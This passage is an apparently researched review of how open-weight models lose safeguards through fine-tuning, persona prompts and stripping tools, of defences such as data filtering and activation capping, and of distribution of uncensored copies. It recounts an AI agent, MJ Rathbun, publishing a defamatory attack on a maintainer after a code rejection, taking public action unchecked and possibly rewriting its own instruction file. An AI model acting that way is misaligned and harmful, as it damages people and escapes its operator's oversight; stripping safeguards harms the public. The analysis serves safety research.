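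Designers of tougher safeguards often report that their safeguards withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when outsiders attack these safeguards, the best last only several hundred training steps. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

### What modified models do when asked

To see how the models in circulation behave, Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for signs of weakened safeguards and found 8,608 repositories (download pages, most holding one model). The search terms included "roleplay" as well as "uncensored", so the total probably includes some models whose makers wanted better fiction and weren't trying to remove safeguards.

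Sokhansanj then gave the same unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations, to 20 of the modified models and to unmodified models. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests. (The preprint gave this figure as 74.1%, which some later work still cites.) Even the unmodified models, with their safeguards intact, complied with 19.2%. Twenty models is a small sample, but the choice of models is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

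Model size made no difference to how well the removal worked. Some modified models with 14 billion weights, which fit on many gaming graphics cards when compressed, complied at least as often as models five times as large.

A model willing to help a criminal is of little use if it knows nothing, however, and a model's size does affect how much it knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured willingness and knowledge separately in two families of models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, harmless in themselves, on biology related to weapons. They then counted how many openly dangerous requests a model would answer, and multiplied the two results to get a rough score for what it could do for someone with bad intentions. The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores with and without its safeguards.

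In the Llama 3 family, scores on the knowledge test rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the model with 405 billion, and removing the safeguards hardly changed them. The intact models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the stripped models answered up to 95%. At 95%, the combined score, which multiplies the two results, would be about 0.52 for the smallest model (0.55 × 0.95) and 0.81 for the largest. Most of the intact models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only those would not see that larger models are more dangerous once their safeguards are removed.

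The true difference between small and large models is probably wider. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the same biology test, so the smallest model's 55% doesn't show that it knows much. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their score is only a proxy. A model may do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones about the same subject, in which case the score overstates the risk.

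The models that users can strip of safety training have improved. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites tests of hacking skill that the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. In those tests, the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025.

Neither study of models stripped of safety training measured persuasion or emotional pressure, which matter more for a companion than biology does. A larger model may well be better at both, but a score based on a biology test doesn't measure either.

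### Refusals lost by accident

Fine-tuning a model for role-play can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the user only wants it to stay in character. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each on material for a different character. On average, the models became better at their roles, but the share of harmful requests they refused fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

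The researchers then repeated the experiment with ten of the characters on three models, using both the ordinary method and their own remedy, SaRFT (Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning). The table shows the share of harmful requests refused, averaged over three test sets.

| Model | Before role-play training | After ordinary role-play training | After role-play training with SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
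| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The choice of character mattered more than the choice of model. After ordinary role-play training, the model that played Queen Catherine still refused 94.0% of harmful requests, and the one that played Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. The model that played Gaston refused 44.7%, and the one that played Freddy Krueger, the murderer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5%. These figures may exaggerate the practical danger of villains, because a refusal rate counts every other reply as a failure, including menacing replies that do little harm because they give no usable instructions. Still, training the model to speak like a villain unintentionally removed most of its refusals.

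SaRFT first looks for the sample replies that damage the model's safety training. It compares three versions of the model: the original, one with a prompt that describes the character, and one whose prompt also tells the model to be unsafe. A reply's role score is log(P_role / P_original) and its unsafe score is log(P_unsafe / P_original), where P is the probability that each version gives to the reply. SaRFT flags the reply if its unsafe score is higher. Since P_original appears in both scores, this happens when the unsafe version of the character is more likely to give the reply than the plain one.

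The training then uses all the replies, but adds a penalty on the flagged ones when the model's output drifts from the original model's. SaRFT flagged about 40% of Freddy Krueger's replies and 20% of Hawking's, so training on the villain included more of this protection. Flagging the same number of replies at random worked less well, with a refusal rate of 82.9% on Llama 3, compared with 87.1% for SaRFT's selection.

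SaRFT restored between just over half and about four-fifths of the lost refusals, depending on the model, and the characters were about as convincing as before. It suits a hobbyist who wants a frightening villain but also wants the model to refuse harmful requests, such as how to poison someone. But the person fine-tuning the model has to choose to use it, so it doesn't stop people who want to remove the refusals.

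Training on harmless material unrelated to role-play can also weaken refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 on how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious training. Each figure comes from the most damaging of 40 settings, so most users who weaken refusals by accident would do less harm than the 0.35 suggests.

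Joel's model had also been merged and quantized (compressed), two other common changes. Casper and colleagues list both among the changes that can weaken a model's safety, and say that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant safeguards against them. This gap matters because nearly all hobbyists run quantized copies, including the many who never fine-tune a model.

### Defences added after pretraining

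If training a model to be Freddy Krueger weakens its refusals, training it to be a decent character might strengthen them. Pang and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They invented a character who was kind, honest and competent at almost everything. They then had a strong model answer about 600 questions from personality tests and a values survey as this character would. Many of the questions were turned into everyday situations, such as an invitation from a new neighbour, so that the model would learn the character and not the questionnaire format. They added 240 harmful requests with refusals in the character's voice, and fine-tuned six small models on all of this data.

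The results were good for most models that had not yet had chat training. When the researchers bypassed the opening words of a refusal, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 17% of requests, compared with 43% after ordinary safety training. It also fully answered 54% of harmless questions that sound alarming, up from 30%.

The method was less reliable for models that already had chat training. With the chat version of Qwen 2.5 3B, attacks that bypassed the opening words succeeded 28.6% of the time after the new training, up from 22.5% before it. Pang and colleagues tested their models only against hostile prompts, not further fine-tuning. Given what role-play training did to Zhao and colleagues' models, a later user who trained the decent character to be a villain could probably undo much of the benefit.

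Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest test of deliberate attacks so far. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, using 40 settings for each combination of tampering and model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, since a model too damaged to be useful isn't much of a threat.

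All 21 models failed, with the worst attack on each pushing its score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so being larger did not protect a model. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's result on the general test from about 45% to 18%. Some models were already fairly unsafe before tampering, such as the chat version of Mistral 7B, which scored 0.64.

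The defences did better against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After careful tuning by the researchers, one defence lowered Qwen3 8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, though the improvement was smaller on other models. Such a defence could still be worth having for a hobbyist who fine-tunes on a large set of downloaded dialogue without knowing that a little of it is harmful.

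### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining data, which supporters of early control favour, comes before any of these defences. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on models with 6.9 billion weights, using the same weapons-related biology as the subject to remove. They worked in five steps:

1. They had a language model draw up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
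2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few to matter and went straight through.
3. In the main phase of training, the researchers discarded everything that the search had caught. In the final phase, one version of the filter sent these documents to a classifier (a small model that sorts text), which rescued the harmless ones. A stricter version discarded them all.
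4. They trained models from scratch on the filtered text, and another on unfiltered text for comparison. Each model saw 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.
5. They attacked the finished models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the subject they had removed, over 10,000 steps.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder form of the biology test and showed no loss in unrelated subjects. They also withstood the whole 10,000-step attack, which was more than ten times as much further training as the best earlier safeguard withstood.

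In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The filtered models learned no weapons biology, while a rival safeguard applied to the finished model quickly stopped working. Most hobbyists fine-tune on fiction rather than virology, so this result is more relevant to them.

O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that the 10,000 steps are much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more. They think the main obstacle is getting good training material, because the collection they used, together with its tests, cost its makers over $200,000. That obstacle is smaller when the missing data are public. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a model of genomes whose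 developers left certain viruses out of its training data. Other researchers fine-tuned it on the missing viral genomes and improved some of its risky abilities.

The filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and did well on 1,000 biology questions when each came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The other safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, stopped models from using the abstracts, so each method covers some of the other's weaknesses. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts.

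The same team also tried teaching models false biology. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' test scores, possibly because even false biology made them better at guessing.

### What later work adds

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found, but in another subject. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, out of the training data for models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They tried removing individual words and phrases as well as whole documents, since an article about something else can contain a single sentence on medicine. When they removed words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the figure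 was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models also withstood hostile fine-tuning about ten times better than models from which the researchers had tried to erase the knowledge after training.

The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model. By contrast, in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, removing trained refusals exposed more knowledge in larger models. If both trends continue, the case for filtering will get stronger as models improve, though 1.8 billion weights is small even for a model run on a home computer.

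In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also repeatedly pushed a model away from predicting such text during pretraining. To bring their 1-billion-weight model up to the medical ability of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

Other work is more cautious. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses formal proofs to argue that a developer can't infer that a model will resist tampering just because the information is gone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that dangerous text is hard to label correctly across an enormous collection. It discusses an alternative that gathers the unwanted knowledge into one part of the model during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release. In one study, this still worked when the labels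 had caught only half of the harmful text, which was too little for filtering to work.

Evidence from models people actually use is thin and somewhat mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI used some of these techniques in its gpt-oss models and reported that versions fine-tuned for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and complain that developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they removed it.

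### Which harms filtering could prevent

O'Brien and colleagues also examined why filtering works less well on toxic text than on biology. They tested models that another team had trained on text with the toxic material removed. These models did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text, and a few bad examples in the prompt were enough to make them misbehave. Some earlier experiments had found that models trained on cleaner text were easier to trick, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise and refuse it.

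O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that developers can find and remove the documents that teach a model scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. A tendency to be cruel, or to go along with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

The table applies the distinction to harms that a character might do.

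| Harm | What the model needs for it | What filtering could do |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Rare technical facts | Remove them, until someone supplies the text or enough training material |
| Help with hacking | Skills that defenders also need | Uncertain, and it might weaken legitimate security work |
| Sexual pressure, abuse or flattery | Ordinary language and stories | Very little |
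| Imitation of a private person | Details that the card's author supplies | Nothing |
| Bad medical advice | A confident tone | Possibly make it worse |

Filtering can make medical advice worse. Rathi and Radford's filtered model answered everyday health questions correctly about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model. A developer could train a filtered model to decline medical questions, and Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learn this better than unfiltered ones. But Joel's merged model might have lost that trained refusal like the others. Wren would then still have written to his aunt, knowing even less about what a month-long cough can mean.

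## How far a written character changes what a model does

Joel's model had lost most of its refusals, but a model that still had them all might have sent his aunt the same reply. Wren's card describes a herbalist who has never left her valley, and such a woman would suggest marsh-root tea for a cough. If a model with all its refusals had sent that reply, the character's text would have undone its safe behaviour without any change to its weights.

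A written character can clearly change what a model does when someone writes it for that purpose. The evidence on ordinary characters is more mixed. In the best-known case, an agent attacked a stranger's reputation in February 2026, but part of the evidence comes from an anonymous witness.

### How a persona steers a model

Pretraining text includes the lines of all kinds of characters, and chat training teaches the model to play one of them, a helpful assistant, by default. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined how firmly three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters keep to that role.

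As a model works, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that reflect what it is processing. A trait such as cruelty can correspond to a direction in these numbers, a pattern that makes the output crueller when more of it is added. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Anthropic researchers and their co-authors, describes such directions. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, the paper also found that training can push a model along these directions in unexpected ways.

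Lu and colleagues wanted the direction that separates the assistant from everybody else, and they found it in four steps:

1. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and put the same 240 questions to the model in every role.
2. They kept the answers in which the model really took on the role, and averaged its activations over them to get one vector (a list of numbers) for each role.
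3. They did the same for the model answering as its usual self.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the assistant's vector.

The result, called the assistant axis, measures how close a model is to its usual character. The roles fell in much the same arrangement in all three models, with reviewers and consultants near the assistant and bards and ghosts far from it.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted it while a model was writing. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally replied that it was Qwen. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes similar steering along an "evil" direction. Given an opening line about a person who discovers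 a flaw in a system, the steered model continued with a plan to wreak havoc on the world.

Someone who writes a character card cannot edit a model's activations directly but can change them with a prompt, and Lu and colleagues used prompts to get their role vectors. Their results also suggest that harmlessness is partly a trait of the assistant character, and so is weaker when a model plays another character. When they steered models toward the assistant end, harmful answers became less common, usually because the model redirected the request toward something harmless rather than refusing.

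### From persona prompts to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues measured how much a hostile prompt can change a model's answers without any change to its weights. They took 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm, from an existing collection. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without the persona, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with it.

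Those figures are a poor guide to what a typical card does. The collection's makers chose personas that were likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence. Some of the answers that counted as harmful were also opinions that suit the character. One persona, an author who wants women kept subordinate, proposed limiting their part in politics, which a novelist might want such a character to say.

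In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, the model first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful one. The further its first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often its second answer was harmful, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model). First answers near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. The choice of role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though the two are about equally far from the assistant.

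Leaving the assistant character therefore seems to make bad behaviour possible, and the rest of the card affects whether it happens. This is fairly good news for Ana, because Wren, her dry old herbalist, can be completely unlike a chatbot without becoming dangerous. Her line about doctors still matters, since she can't count on the model to keep the assistant's caution while playing Wren.

Models can also drift away from the assistant character without a persona prompt. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when a user talked through emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended by encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. A companion character probably combines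 the two problems, because its card moves the model away from the assistant at the start and its users then confide in it.

The researchers' remedy, activation capping, holds the model above a minimum position on the axis. At each of several layers, the software replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where *v* is the assistant axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds two units of the axis and brings it back to 5 (taking *v* to have length 1). If the model is at 7, nothing changes. On the two models for which they give results, capping cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

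None of those four tests covers role-play, and a method that pulls every character toward the assistant may well make characters such as ghosts dull. Capping is also software that runs alongside the weights, so a person with the model's file can leave it out. Capping would suit a company that hosts companions, or a hobbyist who wants a steadier companion.

### Models that play villains badly

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that leading models are too well behaved to play bad people convincingly.

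The researchers, at Tencent and Sun Yat-Sen University, chose 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. They told each model that it was an expert actor, gave it a profile and a scene, and let it continue. A second model then looked for lapses from the character's listed traits and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

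*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the total of the lapses, *D*ₘ the worst single one, and *T* the number of turns the character spoke. A ten-turn scene with two lapses of 4 points each would score 5 − 4 − 0.4 + 1.5, or 2.1.

Models scored an average of 3.21 when playing paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, where characters begin to act for themselves at other people's expense. When playing villains, models lost the most points on hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. For a scene in which two scheming rulers probe each other for weaknesses, Z.AI's GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and shoving. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than plain aggression.

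The pattern held whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing one, and letting models reason before they answered did not help. The evidence that safety training explains the pattern is weaker. Yi and colleagues point to Anthropic's Claude models, known for strong safety training, which ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 entries at playing villains. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the two lowest scores, and the study did not measure how much safety training any model received. Comparing a model with a copy that has had its safety training removed would test the explanation more directly.

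Yi and colleagues graded acting while Lu and colleagues graded harm, so the two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. A Fae queen who shouts is badly acted but endangers nobody, whereas a saboteur who lists workable methods in the flat tone of a manual would lose marks for acting and still count as harmful. Safety training can apparently make a villain unconvincing without making the villain's output safe.

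Models that portray villains poorly also create a safety problem. They support Hartford's complaint about novelists, and they give writers a reason to switch to a model with its safeguards removed or to one fine-tuned for role-play, which loses refusals as a side effect. A writer who only wanted a character who lies convincingly may end up with a model that also answers questions about poisons.

### The MJ Rathbun case

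Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python graphing library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked him. He described the attack in four blog posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

Like many open-source projects, matplotlib was receiving a flood of poor code from AI tools. Its maintainers required a human who understood the change to take responsibility for any new code. An AI agent with a GitHub account in the name of MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) noted that it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had written up that task so that a beginner could learn from it, and he closed the agent's request as a matter of routine. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

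The agent replied with a link to its own blog, where it had published an attack of about 1,100 words. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's central charge, that Shambaugh had closed the request because he "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The post accused him of gatekeeping and, by his account, contained obvious factual errors. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

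The attack persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. The news site Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about the incident because it contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

With help from a reader, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period.

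The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, schedule its own work, and blog often about what it was doing. After that, the operator supervised it with "five to ten word replies". When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, a typical reply was "you respond, dont ask me".

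The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported that the attack had been badly received, the operator told it to "act more professional", then let it run for another six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which is conditional and begins with "if".

The operator rotated the agent between hosted models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did. None of these models had had its safety training removed, and the providers' safeguards still applied, but none stopped the attack. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked for it on their websites. According to the operator, though, nobody asked the agent to write it, so there was no harmful request for the model to refuse. The agent's prompt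 contained a personality, a blog and a rejected piece of code.

#### The soul file beside the default

The operator also published the agent's soul file. The table compares it with OpenClaw's default soul file from April 2026, which Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. The lines Shambaugh quoted from the default in February are also in the April version.

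| Subject | Default file | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | The agent may disagree and have preferences | "Have strong opinions"; never hedge |
| Being challenged | Nothing | "Don't stand down"; push back against humans or AI |
| Public actions | Take care with emails, tweets and anything public; ask when in doubt | Nothing |
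| Private information | "Private things stay private. Period." | A cruder version of the same rule |
| Other limits | Behave like a guest in someone's life; send no half-baked replies | "Don't be an asshole"; "Everything else is fair game." |
| Editing the file | Allowed, if the agent tells the user | The same |

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It has none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, such as nested role-play or strings of odd characters. The most important difference from the default may be that MJ Rathbun's file has no warning about public actions. The default has such warnings in two places, and OpenClaw's current template still includes an instruction to check before taking any public action that nobody asked for.

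Much of the rest probably comes from the ready-made prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide, which tells an agent to delete whatever sounds corporate. Six of the file's rules, on opinions, openings, brevity, humour, bluntness and swearing, match that prompt almost word for word. The guide is undated, so its prompt could instead have been copied from the file, or both could come from an older text. But if the operator pasted the prompt in, the agent rewrote its own file on request and may have deleted the warnings about public actions along with the corporate-sounding rules. The lines with no counterpart in the guide include the ones about being a god, not standing down and free speech.

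#### Who wrote the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

For the first possibility, he points out that the agent produced researched posts of about a thousand words back to back, faster than a person could. The operator's own writing has spelling mistakes and a wandering style that the agent's posts lack. The agent also apologised and attacked no one else, which doesn't fit a deliberate troll. For the second, the operator could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours, waited six days to own up, and remains anonymous. He gives the third a small chance because nothing like this had happened before, and because of an estimate that humans were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network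 for AI agents.

These estimates come from one man, the target of the attack. The 59 hours are good evidence that software was running the account, but they don't show who decided on the attack, because the public record would look the same if the operator had ordered it in one short message. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw bot might do by itself, but added that it is trivial to prompt a bot into such behaviour while staying in control.

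Nobody has verified the soul file either. The agent posted a copy that matches except for the last few lines, which are missing, but whoever controlled the blog could have arranged that. The only public logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub. If the file is genuine, the case shows what hosted models will write and publish under a mild-looking character, but not how often they would do it.

### Mild instructions that combine badly

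Shambaugh describes two versions of the 75% case. In one, the operator wrote a combative file and paid little attention to the result. In the other, the agent became combative by editing itself. He thinks both probably happened to some degree.

A soul file can make an agent combative without containing a malicious line. If it describes an agent that is important, never hedges, doesn't stand down when it is right and calls things out, the agent will treat a rejection as a wrong to put right. A commenter on Hacker News went further and argued that the agent's values were ordinary. In the commenter's view, developers train the agent's underlying models to object to discrimination, and the soul file led the agent to mistake a routine rejection for discrimination. If so, this also helps explain why the models didn't refuse, since a complaint about unfair treatment looks like a good deed.

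The soul file was only one part of the setup. The operator had also given the agent a blog and told it not to ask before replying. If a human had been required to approve each post, the attack would have been held for review, even with the same soul file.

In the closest thing to a controlled test, Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four used the same model and settings as a control agent and differed from it only in their soul files. The other eight kept the default soul file while the researchers varied the model or the operating rules.

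| What varied | Average words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 92 | 10.8 |
| Soul file | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 |
| Operating rules | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 |

The soul file had the widest effect, and the agent that disagreed most had a file instructing it to be a contrarian. Some of this is just agents following instructions, since the agent that averaged nine words had been instructed to speak rarely. The control agent and the four with their own soul files also received a reminder in every session to follow the file, while the agents that tested different models did not. Each condition had only one agent, and any use of "but" or "actually" counted as disagreement.

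Wilson and colleagues measured style, not harm. Their results make it plausible that a line such as "Don't stand down" changes how an agent argues, but don't show that it produces attacks on people. To test that, someone would have to reject the same agent's code many times, removing one line of the file at a time.

Research on personas in general hints at which lines to remove first. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, reports that the story used to frame a task explains several times more of a model's behaviour than the persona does. The persona effects that carry over between stories come from words that correspond to actions. On that basis, "Push back when necessary" is more worrying than the boast about being a god, and the circumstances of the rejection may have mattered more than either.

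### Drift through self-editing

MJ Rathbun's file kept the default invitation for the agent to update the file. An agent that does so can gradually change its own instructions, with each version influencing the next edit.

Before he had seen the real file, Shambaugh sketched how this might have happened. In his scenario, the operator described the agent as a specialist in scientific coding and kept the default lines about being helpful, being resourceful and having opinions. After some edits, the agent might treat a rejection of its code as an attack on its purpose and respond with an indignant post, which would be consistent with the lines about being resourceful and having opinions.

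The operator's statement gives this some support. According to a passage that circulated on Hacker News, the operator couldn't tell which version of the model had added or changed lines such as "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that the drift began there. This explanation is convenient for the operator because it shifts blame to the software. Shambaugh also noticed that some lines contain human-looking mistakes ("Your a scientific programming God!"), while others read like AI writing. The lines that read like AI writing are weaker evidence of gradual drift than they seem, because most of them appear in OpenClaw's guide and could have been added in a single rewrite.

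Wilson and colleagues cite research finding that agents on Moltbook respond strongly to edits of their soul files and hardly at all to social feedback. If that is right, reading other agents' posts would not by itself have changed MJ Rathbun much. The lasting change would have come when the agent added something it had read to its own soul file.

Developers of agent software recognise the problem but have little data on it. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another agent system, gives the example of a code reviewer whose soul file has gradually turned it into a general assistant. Other software still sends it code to review because its name hasn't changed, and the system has no way to detect this. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes a related kind of drift in which the file stays the same. When a long session no longer fits in the model's input, the runtime summarises the older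 part and can drop an instruction. Later steps then build on that omission.

There is still no controlled test of self-editing. To prevent the kind of drift Shambaugh had described, Wilson and colleagues removed their agents' permission to change their soul files. They left it to later work to measure how fast and in what direction agents drift. The MJ Rathbun case therefore remains the main evidence, but it isn't clear whether the agent drifted or the operator wrote the lines and has forgotten or doesn't want to say so.

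Any owner can take the precaution that Wilson and colleagues took and let the agent read its soul file but not write to it. The file then can't drift, and a malicious skill will find it harder to plant instructions there. But this would take away some of the enjoyment for owners who like watching a character develop, and it doesn't help with a file that was combative from the start. Those who want the character to develop could instead keep old versions of the file, as OpenClaw's guide suggests for anyone who wants a stable personality. Before MJ Rathbun's operator came forward, Shambaugh asked for the history of the agent's soul file. Dated copies would have shown when "Don't stand down" first appeared and what the agent had been doing that day.

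## How modified models are copied, and what takedowns achieve

Joel downloaded his "uncensored" merge as a quantized copy, probably from someone other than its maker. If the hub had deleted the original a week earlier, he might not have noticed, because the copy was under a different account. Anyone who wants hubs to control distribution has to deal with these copies. Recent counts show that there are a great many, but that a few accounts make most of them, so people disagree about whether takedowns can work.

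### Who strips models and who copies them

The fullest count of uncensored models is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a model is uncensored, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 accounts known for removing models' safeguards. They found 17,727 repositories and used GPT-5 to sort them into five groups.

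| Group | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original safety-removed models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| False matches | 5,367 |

The repositories date from January 2024 to early March 2026. The "originals" are derivatives of open-weight releases, and the compressed copies are quantized versions of stripped models. Compression made little difference in the tests reported in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), where the compressed models answered 68% of harmful requests and the models they came from answered 72%.

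10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that strip models and at least 1,011 that copy them. Only 24% of the accounts that strip models also copy them. Most people who strip models contribute only occasionally, and 61% published a single model. The accounts that copy models find them on public pages, apparently without arranging it with the makers, and some take requests. The largest has a public request system with about 3,000 discussions.

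Of the stripped models, 41% have 3 to 8 billion weights, a size that suits home computers. About 38% are based on models from Chinese developers, whose share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has stayed near half since. 10a Labs attributes the rise to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese ones. Release rules in one country would therefore still leave many models from elsewhere that people could strip.

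Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took programming skill and some knowledge of how models work internally. Then a free tool automated the job. People published about 89 original safety-removed models a month in the 22 months before the tool, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. In those later months, the number of accounts that had ever produced one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

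The tool accounted for a little over half of the new models. If that share held throughout, it produced about 183 a month, and the other 155 or so were still well above the old rate. Some of those may also have come from the tool, since many model pages don't explain how their makers removed the refusals. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the tool's developer is working to keep it available in case hubs start taking such models down. If it stays available, people could replace the removed models within minutes, even after a thorough takedown.

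### What an average of 2.35 copies hides

The 3,471 originals had 8,164 copies, an average of about 2.35 each. 10a Labs rounds this to 2.4 and says stripped models persist because of this copying, since the copies remain when a hub deletes an original.

But an average of 2.35 copies per model is compatible with most models having none. Suppose that out of 100 models, 10 have 20 copies each, 35 have one and 55 have none. The average is still 2.35, yet deleting the originals would remove 55 of the models from the hub entirely. 10a Labs doesn't publish the distribution, but its examples suggest that it is very uneven. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the average for everyone else is 1.94. Other people also published 73 copies of a single uncensored model that Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned from Hartford.

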